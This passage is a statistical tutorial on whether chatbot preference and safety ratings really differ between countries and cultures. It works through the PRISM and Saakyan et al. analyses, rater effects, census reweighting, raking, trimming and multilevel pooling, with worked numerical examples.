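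Shuffling the country labels, as described in the previous section, shows how much spread would appear if countries did not differ. In the example, most shuffles would give a spread between 5.2 and 8.8 points, and about one in eight would reach the observed 8 points. The best estimate of the true spread is 3.9 points, but the data are also compatible with no differences. With 100 countries instead of 30 and the same observed spread and standard errors, only about one shuffle in 45 would reach 8 points, which would be fairly good evidence that some countries differ.

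Shuffling raters across countries works for any statistic, including a model's rank, but it does not separate raters' preferences from differences in what they judged. In PRISM, each rater's prompts move with the rater, so a larger spread between countries than in the shuffled data could mean that raters in different countries asked about different topics.

### PRISM's rankings by region

In the second case study of their PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues asked whether different groups of people prefer different models. They used the 1,246 raters who had equal numbers of each type of conversation and ranked the 21 models by pairwise rank centrality. This method works as if a group of people used one model at a time. At each step, the group considers a randomly chosen challenger and switches to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's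 score is the share of time the group spends with it in the long run.

To measure the effect of chance, they drew 1,000 random samples of raters at each of several sizes. The number of comparisons used for each ranking fell quickly as the samples shrank.

| Raters in the sample | Comparisons in total | Comparisons per pair of models | Raters per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 35,320 | 168 | 791 |
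| 500 | 14,167 | 67 | 317 |
| 100 | 2,835 | 14 | 63 |
| 50 | 1,417 | 7 | 32 |
| 10 | 283 | 1 | 6 |

With 14 comparisons between two equally good models, each model's share of wins has a standard error of at least 13 percentage points. This helps explain why the samples of 100 people gave no clear order among the ten leading models. In very small samples, almost any model could rank near the top.

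The regional results come from small groups. Llama-7b's seven-place fall in Asia is based on only 60 raters, who provide about as much data as a random sample of 50 to 100 people. Mistral-7b's seven-place rise in Africa is largely a South African result, because 91 of the 118 African-born raters were born in South Africa.

Kirk and colleagues give no intervals for these shifts, which they picked out from 21 models and several regions. Chance alone can produce moves this large. If ten models were so evenly matched that a small sample ranked them in random order, there would be a 52% chance that at least one fell seven or more places from its overall rank, and the same chance that at least one climbed that far. This calculation overstates the noise because real samples keep some information about which models are better. But it also understates the chance of finding a large move somewhere,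 because it covers only ten models in one region.

The random samples therefore show that a seven-place shift is weak evidence of a regional preference, but they don't show that Asian raters want the same things as everyone else. A direct test would draw 60 raters at random from the whole dataset several thousand times and record the largest fall by any model in each draw. If falls of seven or more places were rare, the Asian result would be hard to attribute to chance. The ratings are public, so anyone can run this test.

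The reported shift was smaller for the US, where palm-2 fell four places, as we would expect if the shifts were noise. PRISM has 338 American-born raters, so their ranking is more stable. They also make up nearly a quarter of the dataset, which pulls the overall ranking towards theirs. All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rankings are now useful only for illustrating sampling variation.

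Noise of this kind also leads to worse choices. In another case study, Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 Americans, picked the model with the highest mean score in each sample, and checked how the American raters as a whole had scored it. Smaller samples were more likely to lead to a model that the whole group liked less.

### Culture in eight safety datasets

Saakyan and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether safety ratings differ between cultures by more than chance. They searched major conferences in AI and related fields, followed citations from well-known papers, and found only eight datasets that recorded both demographics and where the raters came from. For each dataset, they added cultural-zone effects to their mixed model of rater and item effects.

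The rater effect accounts for each person's general severity, so a few severe people with many ratings do not make their culture look severe. If cultural zones explain part of that severity, adding the zones to the model reduces the variance of the rater effects. The table gives this reduction, the p-value for adding the zones, and the p-value for adding them to a model that already includes age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

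| Dataset | Fall in rater variance | p-value, zones alone | p-value, zones added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | 18.4% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| DICES-990 | 7.6% | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| D3CODE | 5.2% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Severity | 3.3% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| DIVE | 2.6% | 0.003 | 0.58 |
| NLPositionality | 1.7% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| PRISM | 1.4% | 0.003 | 0.012 |
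| CREHate | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.008 |

In each column of p-values, six datasets show a significant effect of culture after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but the six differ between columns. In DIVE, the effect disappears once the model includes demographics, probably because all of its raters live in the United Kingdom or the United States, where country of birth and ethnicity overlap heavily. In CREHate, the effect appears only after the model includes demographics. NLPositionality shows no effect with or without demographics, but 97% of its raters belong to one cultural zone, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

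Accounting for culture reduces the variance between raters by an average of 5.1%, about the same as accounting for demographics (5.3%). The average drops to 3.2% without CulturalFrames, in which each country judged different pictures. (The range of 1% to 5% in earlier sections covers PRISM, D3CODE and Severity.) In all eight datasets, most of the variation between raters remains after the model accounts for culture.

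The result for PRISM also depends on how the researchers group countries. The cultural zones come from a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Saakyan and colleagues also tested the map's four quadrants and the countries' positions on the axes. For PRISM, the p-value was 0.003 with zones, 0.73 with quadrants, and between 0.65 and 0.90 with positions. For CREHate, the result was significant with quadrants (p = 0.002) but not with zones. The PRISM finding is therefore evidence that ratings differ between some zones, but not that ratings vary with countries' positions on the two axes.

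The estimates for individual zones in PRISM show how much of the difference is noise. Raters scored the safety of the model they had chosen on a 100-point scale, and the table shows how many points lower each zone's ratings were than the English-speaking zone's.

| Cultural zone | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confucian | 7.2 | 1.7 to 12.7 |
| Protestant Europe | 4.7 | 1.5 to 7.9 |
| Latin America | 4.6 | 1.3 to 8.0 |
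| Orthodox Europe | 2.3 | −2.6 to 7.2 |
| African-Islamic | 0.8 | −3.7 to 5.4 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.4 | −2.0 to 2.8 |
| West and South Asia | −0.2 | −2.4 to 2.1 |

Three of the seven intervals exclude zero before any correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference also has the widest interval, as tends to happen when noise is large. The seven estimates have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, or a variance of about 7.5, and their average sampling variance is about 4. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a true standard deviation between zones of about 1.9 points, so roughly half of the variance in the estimates is real, although this figure is imprecise with only seven zones. A standard deviation of 1.9 points between zones is about 0.16 times the standard deviation between raters, close to the 0.15 in the previous section's pooling example.

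### Real on average but unclear for any one country

The overall test for PRISM can detect cultural differences even when it is impossible to tell from the data which countries differ. This is because the test combines evidence from 1,279 raters, while the estimate for each country relies almost entirely on that country's own raters.

Saakyan and colleagues' variance estimates can be used to calculate how uncertain a country's average is. PRISM's raters each scored the safety of their chosen model in about 5.5 conversations, and their personal averages have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The average for a country with 15 raters therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points. If true country values vary by 1.9 points, as the zones' values do, a country whose true value is 1.9 points above the overall average will score below that average in 29% of samples.

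A study would need about 380 raters from a country to detect a 1.9-point difference from the average with 80% power, and no country in PRISM has that many. This comparison is slightly pessimistic, because countries within a zone also differ, so the spread between countries is probably larger than the spread between zones. But with a spread of 1.9 points and 15 raters per country, only 23% of the variance between country averages would reflect real differences, the same share as in this section's first example.

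Good evidence that ratings vary by culture is a reason to recruit raters from more countries, but it doesn't justify making a chatbot stricter in one country on the basis of low safety scores from 15 raters there.

### Which items divide cultures

Differences that are small on average could still be large for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues flagged about 10% of items as ones that only one quadrant would judge unsafe. How many of these flags are due to chance depends on how the method treats small groups of raters.

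A quadrant counts only if it has at least three ratings of the item and its raters are not all of the same gender or age group, or in some datasets the same ethnicity. For each quadrant, the method first assumes that every possible share of people who find the item unsafe is equally likely, then updates this with the ratings. This is more cautious than treating three votes as proof of a majority. With three raters, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe is 94% if all three do and 69% if two do.

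The item's score is the probability of an unsafe majority in one quadrant multiplied by the probability of a safe majority in each of the others. If three raters in one quadrant all call an item unsafe and three in another all call it safe, the score is 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.88. If one of the three raters in the second quadrant calls it unsafe instead, the score is 0.64. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, so the method flags the item.

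Some flags have much stronger support. One D3CODE comment attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. Those two groups alone give a score of 0.98.

Raising the threshold reduces the average share of flagged items across six datasets from 10.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 3.4% at 0.7, 0.4% at 0.9 and 0.09% at 0.95. But small groups cannot reach a high score however strongly they disagree. Even with only two quadrants of equal size, a score of 0.95 requires at least five raters in each and complete agreement within both. Lowering the threshold to catch real disagreements among small groups therefore also lets in many chance results.

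More raters would not remove all the chance flags either. In the previous section's example of two evenly split quadrants, the chance of a flag rises from 22% with three raters in each to about 31% with very large groups, because the result depends only on which side of 50% each quadrant is on. If 52% of people in one quadrant and 48% in another find an item unsafe, the item counts as culturally sensitive although the two groups hardly differ. Larger samples do help when opinion is less evenly divided, because they make a quadrant's estimate less likely to fall on the wrong side of 50%.

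The overall figure of about 10% is also a simple average of six datasets, one of which had only nine usable items, with one flagged. The flagged share ranged from 10.9% to 13.9% in the four larger datasets and was 3% (two of 66 topics) in Severity.

Two of the earlier checks would show how many flags are real. Shuffling the quadrant labels among each item's raters would give the number of flags that chance alone produces. Splitting the raters in half would show how many items flagged by one half are also flagged by the other. DICES-990 suits this best, because the version that Saakyan and colleagues analyzed has an average of 52 ratings per conversation, from only two quadrants.

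### How many differences survive a second look

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) shows what happens to reported group differences when the model accounts for individual raters. It repeats an analysis of POPQUORN, in which 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were. The original model included an effect for each comment but none for each rater, so it treated a person's ratings, about 50 on average, as if they came from different people.

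With that model, 14 of the 16 estimated effects of gender, race, age and education were significant, but none were after Maurer and colleagues added rater effects. The estimates hardly changed, but their standard errors became about 3.6 times as large. For raters aged 25 to 29, for example, the estimated effect stayed at −0.30 points while its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.159. An intraclass correlation of about 0.24 would produce an increase of this size.

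These were demographic differences, but the same mistake would also affect comparisons between countries, because a country label describes the rater, not each rating. The reanalysis does not show that the 14 effects are zero. Several remain fairly large, but 262 raters are too few to tell whether they are real.

Maurer and colleagues also ran a split-half check on D3CODE, fitting the same model to two random halves of its raters. The model included raters' characteristics, features of the comments' language and combinations of the two, and it shrank weak effects towards zero. Roughly half of the effects that stood out appeared in both halves. An effect concerning how raters in Egypt responded to abusive words appeared in only one.

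The effects that appeared in only one half of the data may still be real. Each half has less power than the whole, so a real effect can pass the significance threshold in one half and narrowly miss it in the other. If every effect were real and each half had a two-in-three chance of detecting it, about half of the detected effects would still appear in only one half. Comparing the sizes of the effects in the two halves would be more informative than counting which ones passed the threshold.

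Neither reanalysis gives a general rate at which reported country differences survive, because POPQUORN's effects were not about countries and the D3CODE count mixes country effects with many others. A single rate would be of limited use anyway, because the share of the reported difference that is real varies so much with the question and the number of raters. That share was about 80% for everyday norms with a median of 54 ratings per society, but would be only about 23% for PRISM's safety scores with 15 raters per country. Anyone publishing country averages can report the share for their own data, since calculating it takes only the averages and their standard errors.

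## Reweighting a country's raters to its census

Some groups are more likely to sign up as raters, and if those groups also have different preferences, the country's average will be biased. When a census shows how common each group is, an analyst can give more weight to raters from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. This can remove part of the bias, but it also makes the estimate noisier, and with a few dozen raters the extra noise can cause more error than the bias did.

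### Poststratification

Poststratification averages group estimates with weights equal to each group's share of the population:

1. Sort the raters into groups whose sizes the census reports, such as people under 45 and people aged 45 or over.
2. Compute the average preference in each group, counting each rater once.
3. Multiply each group's average by the group's census share and add up the results.

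As a formula, the estimate is

Σ (census share of group g) × (average of group g's raters)

Suppose a country has 60 raters, 48 under 45 and 12 older, but the census shows that half of all adults are under 45. In both the sample and the population, 70% of the younger group and 40% of the older group prefer model A. The unweighted share is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64%. The poststratified share is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55%, which is the true share.

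Weighting each rater by their group's census share divided by its share of the sample produces the same answer. The weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for a younger rater and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for an older one, so each older rater counts as much as four younger ones.

### The cost of unequal weights

When a few raters carry much of the weight, the estimate depends heavily on who those few people happen to be. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the resulting design effect:

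design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)² = 1 + cv²

Here w is a rater's weight, n is the number of raters, and cv is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, the weights add up to 60 and their squares to 93.75, so the design effect is 60 × 93.75 / 3,600, or about 1.56. The effective sample size is 60 / 1.56, or about 38, so the weighting reduces precision as much as losing 22 raters would.

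Kish's formula assumes that the groups have similar preferences. A more exact variance for the poststratified estimate is

Σ (census share)² × (variance among the group's raters) / (number of raters in the group)

This gives a standard error of 7.8 percentage points, close to the 8.0 from Kish's formula. The two can differ much more. If every younger person preferred A and no older person did, the poststratified share would be 50% in every sample, so its standard error would be zero, but Kish's effective sample size would still be 38.

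### When weighting lowers the total error

Weighting is clearly worthwhile in the example. The unweighted estimate has a standard error of 6.0 points and a bias of 9 points. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a root mean squared error, or typical total error, of 10.8 points. The weighted estimate has no bias from age, so its total error equals its standard error of 7.8 points.

If 60% of younger people and 50% of older people prefer A, the true share is still 55%, but the unweighted estimate is biased by only 3 points. Weighting then raises the total error from 7.0 points to 8.0. The table shows how the result depends on the number of raters when one in five is in the older group.

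| Raters | 70% and 40% prefer A: unweighted | Weighted | 60% and 50% prefer A: unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 13.1 | 16.1 |
| 60 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 300 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

With 15 raters, weighting slightly increases the total error even when the age groups differ by 30 points. It starts to help at about 19 raters with that gap, but only at about 160 with a 10-point gap. Most countries in PRISM have fewer than 19 raters.

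The usual rule is to weight on characteristics that predict both participation and preference. A characteristic that predicts only participation makes the weights unequal without removing any bias. Little and Vartivarian (2005) tested the rule in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* by simulating surveys of 400 people in which about half responded. They divided people into ten groups and varied how strongly the groups predicted participation and the survey answer.

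| | Groups strongly predict the answer | Groups do not predict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Groups strongly predict response | weighting cuts total error by 85% | weighting raises it by 55% |
| Groups weakly predict response | weighting cuts it by 28% | weighting raises it by 1% |

The groups' link with the answer matters more. Weighting helped whenever the groups predicted the answer, partly because it also corrects chance imbalances between the sample and the population. *An Appraisal of Common Reweighting Methods*, a study of two Norwegian household surveys, likewise found that a stronger association with the outcome is always useful.

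Age is a good candidate for reweighting when raters compare chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Noise probably accounts for some of these shifts, but it is unlikely to explain why age had about twice the effect of the others, because the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons. The study didn't test education or gender.

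This kind of outside evidence is needed because ratings from one country seldom show whether a characteristic matters. With 48 younger and 12 older raters, the estimated gap between the two groups has a standard error of about 16 points, so it is hard to tell a gap of 10 points from one of 30.

Little and Vartivarian suggest estimating the total error with and without weights and using whichever estimate has less. They estimate the bias from the distance between the two estimates, after subtracting the part expected from noise. In the 60-rater example, this method would choose weighting in about 70% of samples when the gap is 30 points and weighting is the better choice, but also in nearly a quarter of samples when the gap is 10 points and weighting is the worse choice. Choosing the weighting variables before looking at the results is safer.

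### Raking to several totals

Poststratifying on age and education together requires the census count for every combination, such as older people without a degree. Raking needs only the separate totals for age and for education. It adjusts the weights to match the age totals, then the education totals, and repeats until both match.

Suppose 36 of the 60 raters have a degree, but the census share is 30%, which would be 18 of the 60. The table shows the sum of the weights in each group as raking proceeds. The targets are 30 for younger people and 18 for people with a degree.

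| | Younger, degree | Younger, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree | All younger | All with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 30 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 48 | 36 |
| Match age | 18.8 | 11.3 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 33.8 |
| Match education | 10 | 18 | 8 | 24 | 28 | 18 |
| Match age again | 10.7 | 19.3 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 30 | 18.2 |
| After a few more rounds | 10.6 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 30 | 18 |

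Each step multiplies every weight in a group by the group's target total divided by its current total. To match age, for example, the analyst multiplies every younger rater's weight by 30 / 48. Adjusting for one characteristic breaks the match on the other, but by less each time.

The final weights range from 0.35 for a younger rater with a degree to 3.8 for an older rater without one. The effective sample size is 30, down from 38 when weighting by age alone. The six older raters without a degree make up a tenth of the sample but now carry 38% of the weight.

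Raking matches a sample to the population total for each variable, but the shares for combinations of variables can still be wrong. In a survey of American volunteers described in Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* (2018), the share of registered voters was 17 points too high overall and 36 points too high among Hispanic adults. After raking to the national registration rate, it was still 14 points too high among Hispanic adults, so the estimate of how many of them had voted was also wrong.

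An analyst can also rake to combinations of characteristics, but the groups quickly become tiny. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (Gelman, 2018) describes the choice between missing important combinations and getting extremely noisy weights. A multilevel model, covered in a later section, can estimate small groups more reliably. Without one, an analyst with 60 raters can use at most about two or three characteristics with two categories each.

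### Empty cells

A cell is one combination of characteristics, such as women aged 18 to 24 with a degree. Poststratification fails if a cell contains no raters, because no weight can make up for missing answers. Only 7% of PRISM's raters are 65 or older. At that rate, a country with 15 raters has about a one in three chance of having nobody in that age group.

The usual remedy is to merge the empty cell with a neighboring one, for example by combining people aged 55 to 64 with those aged 65 or over. This assumes that the two groups have the same preferences, so it makes sense to merge groups that are likely to agree, even if they are not adjacent in the census table. Merging can also hide the absence of part of the population. Prolific now builds its representative samples with a single age group for everyone aged 55 or over, so a sample could match the census proportions for its age groups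 without including anyone over 70.

Cells with one rater are nearly as difficult. Prolific's standard sample divides people into 50 cells by age, sex and ethnicity, and its minimum size is 300, an average of six people per cell. In a sample that size, a group that makes up 0.2% of the population should supply 0.6 of a participant. Prolific includes at least one person from each group, so one person's views can stand for the whole group. An analyst also cannot use a single rater to estimate how much people within a cell differ from each other, so the variance formula doesn't work for that cell.

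### Trimming weights or discarding raters

Trimming caps the largest weights, which brings back some of the bias but reduces the noise. In the example with two age groups, an analyst might count an older rater twice as much as a younger one instead of four times. The older group then has a third of the total weight instead of half, and the effective sample size rises from 38 to 54.

Another way to match the census is to discard raters from the groups that are too large. Here that would mean keeping all 12 older raters and a random 12 of the 48 younger ones. The table compares the total error of each method, in percentage points.

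| | 70% and 40% prefer A | 60% and 50% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| Trimmed weights | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Full weights | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Discarding 36 younger raters | 9.7 | 10.1 |

Trimming comes close to the best result in both cases, so it is a good option when nobody knows how much the groups differ. But the cap is a judgment call, and the analyst should set it in advance. Little and Vartivarian mention a more systematic alternative, a model that evens out the weights, and does so more strongly when the characteristics have little to do with the answer.

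Discarding younger raters removes the same bias as full weighting, but in this example it is always noisier because it throws away answers that would have made the younger group's average more precise. The result also depends on which younger raters the analyst happens to keep. Discarding is more convenient, though, because the remaining answers need no weights and so work with any statistical or training software.

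Discarding raters makes more sense when data are plentiful than when a country has only a few dozen raters and needs them all. *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data* (Meng, 2022) discusses drawing small representative samples from very large datasets.

### PRISM's rebalanced samples

Kirk and colleagues discarded some participants to bring PRISM's British and American samples closer to the census. Prolific had supplied both as representative samples, but their demographics had drifted. Cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who came back after others had taken their places. Prolific also reassigns places that are slow to fill, such as those for people over 65, to other groups.

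| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 341 | 386 |
| Eligible for rebalancing | 283 | 297 |
| After rebalancing | 243 | 230 |

(The text of the paper's appendix swaps the two recruitment totals. The figures here follow its recruitment table, which agrees with where the raters said they lived.)

Raters were eligible if they had reported their age, gender and ethnicity and belonged to the subset with equal numbers of each type of conversation. Kirk and colleagues had to leave out non-binary raters because the census tables had no such category. They then calculated how many people with each combination of age, gender and ethnicity a census-matched sample of 300 would contain, and drew that many at random from each group. If a group had too few raters, they took everyone in it.

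Some targets were impossible to meet. The target for Black women aged 18 to 24 in one cell was 0.83 people, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to draw. After rebalancing, the samples still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the American sample had too many White people.

Kirk and colleagues note that the smaller samples may represent the population less well on characteristics they did not match, since chance imbalances grow as a sample shrinks. Weighting all 297 eligible Americans would have given a more precise estimate than keeping only 230, as long as the design effect stayed below 297 / 230, or 1.29. For the United Kingdom, the limit is 1.16. Closing the remaining gaps as well would need larger weights, which could push the design effect above these limits. The American and British samples are PRISM's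 two largest, and a country with 15 raters has too few to match age, gender and ethnicity at once.

### The interval after weighting

The interval for a weighted estimate has to allow for the unequal weights. In the example, the standard error is 7.8 points, and the 12 older raters account for 82% of the variance. Because so few raters contribute most of the variance, the t value should be about 2.1, roughly the value for a sample of 17, instead of the 2.0 for a sample of 60. The interval runs from 38% to 72%.

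The unweighted interval is narrower, at about 52% to 76%, but it is centered on about 64% instead of the true 55%. Over repeated samples, such intervals would contain the true value only about 70% of the time.

For more complicated figures, such as Bradley-Terry strengths with raked weights, the bootstrap is easier. An analyst resamples whole raters, to allow for clustering, and recomputes the weights in every new sample. Keeping the original weights would ignore that weighting brings each new sample back to the same census totals, and in the example it would give a standard error of 8.2 points instead of 7.8. *The effect of multiple weighting steps on variance estimation* reviews earlier studies with differing results. Two found that recalculating the weights was necessary, while in a survey of student grants it made little difference.

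Recomputing the weights for each bootstrap sample can fail when a country has few raters. If a country has 15 raters and three are older, about 3.5% of the bootstrap samples contain no older rater. The analyst then has to merge groups in those samples or use the variance formula instead.

### How much bias weighting removes in practice

The calculations so far assume that older raters have the same preferences as older people in general. Researchers can't check this for chatbot preferences, because the true national figures are unknown, but they can check similar assumptions for questions that official statistics also cover.

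In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested weighting methods for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They collected over 30,000 interviews from three companies that survey online volunteers, and compared 24 results with those of high-quality government surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting. The best method reduced it to about 6 points, leaving roughly 70% of the error.

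The choice of variables mattered more than the weighting method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the usual demographics removed a further 1.4 points of error, while more elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The added variables helped most on questions closely related to them. For questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points without weights, 19.4 with demographic weights and 10.6 with the political variables added.

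With raking, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

Demographic weighting may have had little to correct in this test because the companies had already filled quotas for each group. Outside the United States and the United Kingdom, PRISM balanced its national samples only by gender, and not in every country, so weighting by age or education could remove more bias there. But it would rely on far fewer raters than the 2,000 in Pew's smallest samples.

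Gelman objected that the test left out multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), and argued that elaborate methods are useful because they let an analyst adjust for more variables. Mercer replied that MRP needs a separate model for each question, which is impractical for a survey with about 90 of them. He also warned against assuming that MRP can fix any sample, since its best-known successes relied on powerful variables such as party. Pew later tried MRP on the four questions with the largest errors. It did no better than raking on national estimates, but it removed 12 more points of bias from the estimate of how many Hispanic adults voted in 2012. Mercer's practical objection does not apply to an analyst with only one or two preference figures per country.

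Large errors also remained after weighting in other tests. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys* reports that weighting reduced errors by 24% for Pew and 10% for Google's survey service. In Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, weighted samples of volunteers had an average error of 5.8 points on 28 questions, compared with 2.6 points for panels that recruit from random addresses. The volunteer samples' average error was about 11 points for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults.

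Much of that error seems to come from people who answer without reading. In the volunteer samples, 8% of all adults and 19% of Hispanic adults said yes to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% of all adults on the random panels. Weighting up a scarce group increases the error if the group contains many careless respondents. The problem may be smaller in PRISM, where people had to write their own messages to the models.

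Companies that sell volunteer samples dispute Pew's comparisons. YouGov, replying to an earlier test, questioned whether Pew's own panel counted as a probability panel. Enns, Goranson and colleagues, writing for the survey company Verasight, say that Verasight's panel compares very well with random samples. Both companies have a commercial interest, but quality does differ between suppliers. Average errors in Pew's three volunteer samples ranged from 5.0 to 6.4 points. Pew did not name the suppliers, so its results cannot show how Prolific would have done.

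### Why a large biased sample can be worth so little

If weighting leaves a bias behind, recruiting more of the same people cannot remove it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, puts this in an exact formula for the error of an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether that person is in the dataset. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. In a random sample it is zero on average, but when people choose whether to take part, it usually is not.

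From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because a larger biased sample gives a narrower interval around the wrong value. The paradox depends on error bars that show only the sampling error, according to a comment in the blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021).

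By the same reasoning, if a 6-point bias remains after weighting, as in Pew's tests, a country's estimate can be no more accurate than one from roughly 70 randomly chosen people, however many volunteers take part. A random sample of that size has a standard error of about 6 points for a share near 50%. With 60 raters and a standard error of 7.8 points, the same bias raises the total error to 9.8 points, so noise and bias matter about equally.

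*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) applied Meng's formula to two large surveys about COVID-19 vaccines. One of them recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week and persistently overestimated how many Americans had received a vaccine. Its ranking of the states in March 2021 had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with official data. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found a similar pattern in India, where the international version of the Facebook survey was less accurate than a smaller designed poll.

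Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the American survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* that Meng's formula applies only to estimates of a level, such as the national vaccination rate. They had designed the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places. A bias that is similar everywhere can leave these intact. In March, the states' true rates were still close together, which made them hard to rank. By early May, when the states had diverged, the rank correlation between the survey's estimates and official data had reached 0.8. They also point out that the formula does not account for people who misreport their own vaccination.

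Their reply is less reassuring for comparisons between countries, because the Facebook survey recruited the same way in every state, while PRISM's English requirement excludes a very different share of adults in each country.

### What census weights cannot repair

Census weights correct each group's share of the sample, but they cannot add people whom the study excluded from every group or make the raters within a group more typical of it.

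English fluency is the clearest case. In the first section's invented country, only the 20% of adults who speak fluent English could take part, and 70% of them preferred A. If fluency is equally common at every age, weighting by age removes none of the 16-point bias. Weighting by education might help a little, because people without a degree are less likely to speak English, but the raters without a degree would still all be fluent. Without any data on the other 80% of adults, the raters' answers show only that the national share preferring A is between 14% and 94%.

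The same applies to people who don't use the internet, who made up more than 10% of Americans when Pew ran its 2018 study. Prolific warns that its representative samples do not fully represent people who don't use online research platforms. An older rater on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology than most people their age, in which case a weight of 2.5 gives an unusual person's answers 2.5 times the influence.

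Attitudes are harder still, because a census doesn't record them. People who are curious about AI may be more likely both to join a study of chatbots and to enjoy the answers. Pew's results suggest looking for a variable more closely related to the subject than age or gender, such as whether a person has used a chatbot before, which PRISM recorded. An analyst could weight on it in any country where a good national survey included the same question at about the same time. The timing matters because chatbot use has grown quickly since PRISM's raters took part in 2023.

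Researchers can partly test whether their weights work. Lohr, Riddles and Morganstein, in *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, compare an estimate from everyone selected for a survey with a weighted estimate from those who responded. If the two disagree, the weights may not have removed the bias. In PRISM, an analyst could compare the opening survey answers of all 1,500 participants with the weighted answers of the 1,396 who later talked with the models. This would test for bias in who dropped out, but not for bias in who joined. To test for that, a future study could ask its raters a few questions from a national survey, such as questions about religion or trust in technology companies, and check whether weighting brings their answers closer to the national figures.

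## Pooling countries in a multilevel model before reweighting

Census weights cannot correct for a country having no older raters, and they usually make an estimate from 15 people noisier. A multilevel model eases both problems by using data from raters in other countries. It moves each country's estimate towards a common value and predicts the preferences of groups that have no raters in that country. Weighting these predictions by each group's census share then gives a national estimate.

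### How far each estimate moves

Suppose 70% of a country's raters prefer model A, while the average across countries is 55%. The raters' answers typically miss the country's true share by the standard error, SE. The general mean typically misses it by τ, the standard deviation of the true country values, which an analyst can estimate from the observed spread as described earlier. If both errors follow bell curves, the most accurate combination weights each figure by one over its squared error:

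estimate = (own share / SE² + general mean / τ²) / (1 / SE² + 1 / τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by SE² × τ² shows that the weight on the country's own data is

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

and the rest of the weight goes to the general mean. Suppose τ is 5 points. A standard error of 12 points, which is what about 15 raters provide, gives a weight of 25 / (25 + 144), or 0.15. The estimate is then 55 + 0.15 × 15, or about 57%. A standard error of 3 points takes about 230 raters. It gives a weight of 0.74 and an estimate of 66%.

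The typical error of the pooled estimate is τ × SE / √(τ² + SE²). The table compares it with the errors from using only the country's raters or only the general mean.

| | 15 raters: estimate | Typical error | 230 raters: estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own raters only | 70% | 12 points | 70% | 3 points |
| General mean only | 55% | 5 points | 55% | 5 points |
| Partial pooling | 57% | 4.6 points | 66% | 2.6 points |

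With 15 raters, pooling cuts the typical error from 12 points to 4.6. But the general mean, which ignores the country's raters, has an error of only 5 points, so most of the gain comes from knowing that countries are fairly similar and very little comes from the 15 raters.

The general mean is closer to an average of countries than to an average of raters, because the model weights each country in proportion to 1 / (τ² + SE²). With τ at 5 points, PRISM's 338 American-born raters together get only about five times the weight of 15 raters from another country, despite being more than 22 times as numerous.

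### From pooled estimates to a national figure

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) combines this pooling with a census table. For a choice between two models, the steps are:

1. Write an outcome model. The log-odds of preferring A, ln(p / (1 − p)), is the sum of a general level, effects for characteristics such as age and education, and a country effect. If raters answer more than once, the model also needs an effect for each rater.
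2. Add country predictors, such as region or national income. The model then pulls each country towards the value predicted for countries like it, instead of towards the general mean.
3. Find a census table that gives the number of people with each combination of characteristics in each country.
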